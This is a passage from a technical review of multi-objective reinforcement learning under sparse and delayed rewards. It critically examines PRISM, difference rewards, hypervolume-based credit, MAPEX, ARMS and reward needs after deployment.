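Training adds the squared violation of this rule to the policy's loss. Van der Knaap and colleagues weight this term between 0.001 and 1, choosing the weight separately for each robot. The term is meant to keep a robot that has learned to flex a leg from having to learn to extend it from scratch.

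This is an odd symmetry for these robots. In the standard simulator, the hopper's knee bends in only one direction, so the robot can't reach the mirror image of a bent knee. The walker's natural symmetry swaps its left and right legs, which this rule doesn't do. A policy that obeyed the rule exactly would also apply no torque whenever all the joints were straight and still. Van der Knaap and colleagues prove that the class of symmetric policies is no more complex than the class of all policies, so the bound on how far performance can drop in new episodes is at least as good, but they don't prove that the class contains good policies.

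### How much each part contributes

The table compares hypervolumes, averaged over ten trials. The hopper's figures are in millions and the others in thousands.

| Robot | Delayed reward | Even split with symmetry | Network without symmetry | PRISM | True dense rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 8.4 | 13.8 | 14.2 | 15.8 | 13.0 |
| Walker | 33.4 | 46.7 | 45.8 | 47.7 | 42.1 |
| Half-cheetah | 9.7 | 9.8 | 19.0 | 22.5 | 17.0 |
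| Swimmer | 10.9 | 10.9 | 12.0 | 12.1 | 12.1 |

PRISM's largest gains are on the half-cheetah, where its hypervolume is 132 per cent above the result with delayed reward and 32 per cent above that with true dense rewards. On each robot, the network alone accounts for roughly three quarters to nine tenths of the improvement over delayed reward, and symmetry adds the rest.

Surprisingly, agents trained with PRISM outperform agents trained on the true dense rewards that PRISM tries to reconstruct. Van der Knaap and colleagues suggest that the network exaggerates the reward in good stretches of an episode and so gives clearer guidance. Part of the lead may also come from the symmetry term, which the agents with dense rewards didn't have. Splitting the reward evenly across steps gives no information about which steps were good, yet with the symmetry term it also beat the true dense rewards on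 the walker. Without that term, the network's lead over dense rewards is within the margin of error on the hopper and half-cheetah. Training on dense rewards with the symmetry term would have settled the matter, but the published comparisons don't include it.

PRISM's lead over dense rewards also depends on the learning algorithm. When the researchers replaced CAPQL with GPI-PD, another multi-objective algorithm, PRISM still did far better than delayed reward, but it only matched dense rewards on the hopper and fell about 5 per cent short on the walker. On the half-cheetah it had a larger hypervolume than dense rewards but a much lower expected utility, 100 compared with 165. PRISM is therefore good at recovering performance lost when rewards are delayed, but the evidence that it improves on true dense rewards is weak.

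### Does the learned reward preserve the best policy?

Van der Knaap and colleagues describe their network as learning a "scaled opportunity value" that preserves the optimal policy. The term comes from Laud's work on reward shaping. If V(s) is the value of state s under an optimal policy, the shaping term is

k[γV(s′) − V(s)] + (k − 1)r

Adding this to the ordinary reward r gives

k[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

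This is potential-based shaping with the ideal potential, multiplied by a constant k, so it does preserve the best policies.

The learned network has no such guarantee. Its training error does not involve V, and its only link to the theory is that it builds its output by adding successive corrections, which resembles adding a shaping term. The training target also conflicts with the theory. If the three-step episode with a total of 6 is the best possible, V is 6 at the start and 0 at the end. Without discounting, the scaled opportunity values then sum to k(0 − 6) + (k − 1) · 6 = −6, and adding the ordinary reward brings the total to 0, whereas PRISM trains its network to make the sum 6.

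A weaker guarantee holds without discounting. If the predicted total is within ε of the true total in every possible episode, the policy with the highest predicted return on this objective is at most 2ε worse than the true best. But the error is small only on episodes like those in the training data, and the policy may move far from these. The symmetry term can also penalise the best policy, even if the predictions are perfect. The proof that potential-based shaping leaves the Pareto front unchanged therefore doesn't extend to PRISM.

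### Sharing credit among several agents

When a team of agents earns a reward, the learning algorithm has to work out which agents contributed to it, as well as which steps. With several objectives, an agent can help with one and hinder another.

A *difference reward* compares the team's result with what it would have been without one agent:

Dᵢ = G(everyone's actions) − G(the same actions, with agent i's replaced by a default)

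where G is the team's score. Yliniemi and Tumer (2014), in *Multi-Objective Multiagent Credit Assignment Through Difference Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, concluded that proper credit assignment matters as much as the choice of multi-objective algorithm.

Mannion, Devlin and colleagues tested this in *Reward shaping for knowledge-based multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning*, using a model beach with five sections and 50 tourists of two types. Each tourist can stay or move to a neighbouring section. One objective rewards sections for being close to capacity, and the other rewards them for an even mixture of types. A section with x tourists and a capacity of 3 scores x·exp(−x/3) on capacity. The third tourist raises this score from 1.027 to 1.104 and so receives a difference reward of about 0.08. A fourth would lower it to 1.054 and receive about −0.05. Under the global reward,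 all 50 tourists receive the same capacity score, at most about 4.4, and one tourist's effect on it is hard to detect.

Over 50 runs, agents with difference rewards found all 12 outcomes on the true Pareto front. Agents that received the global reward or only their own section's score found none. Agents with a potential that drew tourists to the middle section found 10. With 100 tourists, agents with difference rewards found 16 of 19 outcomes, and agents using any other method found none. The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers rescaled each kind of reward by its own range before adding the objectives with equal weights. As a result, the weight of capacity relative to mixture is higher under difference rewards than under the global reward, by a factor of about 1.5 with 50 tourists and about 2.3 with 100.

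Mannion and colleagues also prove that difference rewards preserve the ranking of each agent's actions on every objective. The subtracted score doesn't depend on what agent i does, so it lowers the reward for all of that agent's actions equally. The proof assumes deterministic transitions and compares immediate rewards in a single state. In a longer task, an agent's action can change what the others do later, which changes the subtracted scores. The beach problem lasts one step, so it doesn't test this effect.

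Difference rewards don't help before the first success. If two rovers must observe a target together and only one is there, the team scores zero with or without that rover, so it gets no credit for being in position.

### Credit without weights

*Multi-Objective Credit Assignment for Multiagent Systems* (Thakar, Dixit and Tumer, 2024) avoids weighing the objectives by measuring an agent's contribution to hypervolume. The method evolves a population of teams, and for each agent in a team, it replaces that agent with a default and calculates how much the hypervolume of the team's non-dominated set falls.

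Suppose the set contains one team that scores (8, 2) on two objectives and another that scores (5, 5). Measured from (0, 0), they cover an area of 31. If replacing one agent in the second team reduces its score to (5, 1), the first team dominates it and the area falls to 16, so that agent's credit is the difference, 15. If replacing a teammate instead gives (4, 5), the area falls to 28 and the teammate's credit is 3. The program favours agents with high credit when it builds new teams. One weakness is that credit depends on the other teams in the population. If another team also scored (5, 5), both agents would get zero credit.

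*Towards Multiagent Coordination under Multiple Objectives and Sparse Rewards* (Thakar, 2026) reports improvements of up to 20 per cent on sparse-reward rover tasks. In one example, the method found valuable central targets that several rovers had to observe at once, and scored 19.5 and 16.5 on the two objectives, compared with 15.5 on both without this form of credit. *Multi-Objective Multiagent Credit Assignment in NSGA-II Using Difference Evaluations* (Yliniemi and Tumer, 2015) found that difference evaluations could greatly improve performance or destroy it, depending on how the evolutionary algorithm used them.

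*Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to policy-gradient agents. A shared critic estimates the team's value separately for each objective. It compares the team's actions with a baseline that varies one agent's action and holds the others fixed. Each agent gets one credit per objective, and its own preferences determine how these credits are combined.

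### Blending specialists

*Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (Thakar, Dixit and Tumer, 2026) introduces MAPEX, which starts with policies that have each mastered one objective. It uses the recorded experience of these specialists to train new policies that make different trade-offs between the objectives. MAPEX handles several objectives, but only in tasks with a single agent.

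It first looks for a gap in the current Pareto front. If the policies on either side score (10, 2) and (2, 6), their midpoint is (6, 4), so MAPEX draws 60 per cent of its training data from the first specialist and 40 per cent from the second. Scaled to length one, the weights are 0.83 and 0.55. For each recorded action, critics estimate its advantage on each objective over the new policy's choice. MAPEX combines these into a mixed advantage A and trains the new policy to imitate the action with a weight of

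min(exp(A/β), ωmax)

where β controls how selective the imitation is and ωmax caps the weight. An action with an advantage of +1 on the first objective and −1 on the second has A = 0.28, so at β = 1 it gets a weight of 1.32. The reverse action gets 0.76.

On five simulated robot tasks, MAPEX produced Pareto fronts comparable to those of established methods with far fewer new samples. The size of the reduction is unclear because Thakar and colleagues report that MAPEX used 0.001 per cent of the baseline's samples, a factor of 100,000, but elsewhere say that other methods use up to 1,000 times as many. Neither figure includes the samples used to train the specialists.

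Thakar proposes training specialists on single sparse objectives and then blending them, so that the agent doesn't have to find rare rewards and learn trade-offs at the same time. The combined framework, which would also cover several agents, is still a plan. One obstacle is that MAPEX trains critics for every objective on each specialist's data. If the legged robot's energy specialist has learned to lie still, its data contain no successful walk, and a critic trained on that data can't learn which actions lead to one.

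### Learning a reward from rankings

*ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) addresses sparse reward among several agents, but each agent has only one reward. It repeatedly draws pairs of recorded 16-step segments and trains a network to assign a higher total reward to the segment that earned more. The agents then train only on the network's rewards.

Abboud and Gal prove that if the learned reward ranks every trajectory in the same order as the true one, each agent's best responses and the team's equilibria stay the same. The result requires a deterministic world, because two rewards can rank outcomes identically but rank their averages differently. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 2 and 3. A certain 2 is better than an even chance of 0 or 3, which averages 1.5. If the learned reward assigns them 0, 2 and 10, the order is the same, but the gamble now averages 5 and looks better than the certain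 2. Agents that act at random during training create such gambles for one another.

The tests used a 20-by-20 grid where agents had to reach a series of goals without blocking each other. Agents earned 0.01 for each step onto a waypoint and received this reward every 20 steps. Sixteen agents trained with independent PPO collected 2,156 points of the original reward with ARMS, 1,307 with a distance-based potential, and 1,213 without shaping. The advantage of ARMS disappeared when the reward was dense.

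However, the agents behind these figures had learned to step back and forth over waypoints, and all 16 together reached only about one goal every two episodes. A network that ranks segments by a flawed reward will reproduce the flaw. With 32 agents, more exploration raised the number from two or three goals per episode to about 30. Abboud and Gal give these figures only for ARMS, so we can't tell whether it reached more goals than the alternatives.

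Rarer rewards would also leave fewer pairs of segments to rank, because two segments without reward tie. When rewards arrive every 30 steps, about 22 per cent of random pairs of 16-step segments contain no reward. With one success in 1,000 episodes, nearly every pair would tie.

### Policies that need rewards after training

A trained agent with one objective can usually work without a reward signal. Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* that an agent with several objectives may still need one if preferences between those objectives are non-linear.

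In one example, the designer wants to maximize the lower of two reward totals in each episode. The first step gives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, and the agent then chooses between the same two rewards. If the agent has access to the first reward, it can choose the other and always end with (4, 4), for a score of 4. Without that information, it repeats the first reward half the time and scores 0, so its average is 2. The agent therefore needs its accumulated rewards as part of its state, even after it has stopped learning.

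Measuring rewards after training is easy in a video game but can be difficult for a robot whose training rewards came from motion-capture cameras or a simulator's internal variables. Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the rewards. But the model would predict the average, (2, 2), for the first step, which doesn't help the agent choose. If another route always gives (3, 3), the agent should take it and score 3. It will learn this only if it trains with the predicted rewards from the start.

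Sparse reward can remove the need to track accumulated reward or make it harder to meet. Vamplew and Foale list one exception to this need: if all rewards arrive on the last step, there is nothing to accumulate beforehand. The state must still contain whatever the final reward depends on. The legged robot's final reward depends on its peak torque over all ten seconds, so the robot may need to keep track of that peak. If only one objective's reward is delayed until the end, the agent may still need running totals for the others.

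A delayed reward causes more trouble when it covers earlier events. If the agent in the example learned only at the end whether its first step had earned (4, 0) or (0, 4), the information would come too late, even with perfect reward sensors. A network like PRISM's could estimate the running total, but its estimates along the way could be wrong even if the final total is right. In the three-step episode, the running total after action A is 1 under the true rewards but 4 under the misplaced split. An agent that relied on the misplaced split would count 4 of its final 6 as already earned, and might turn to the other objective too soon.
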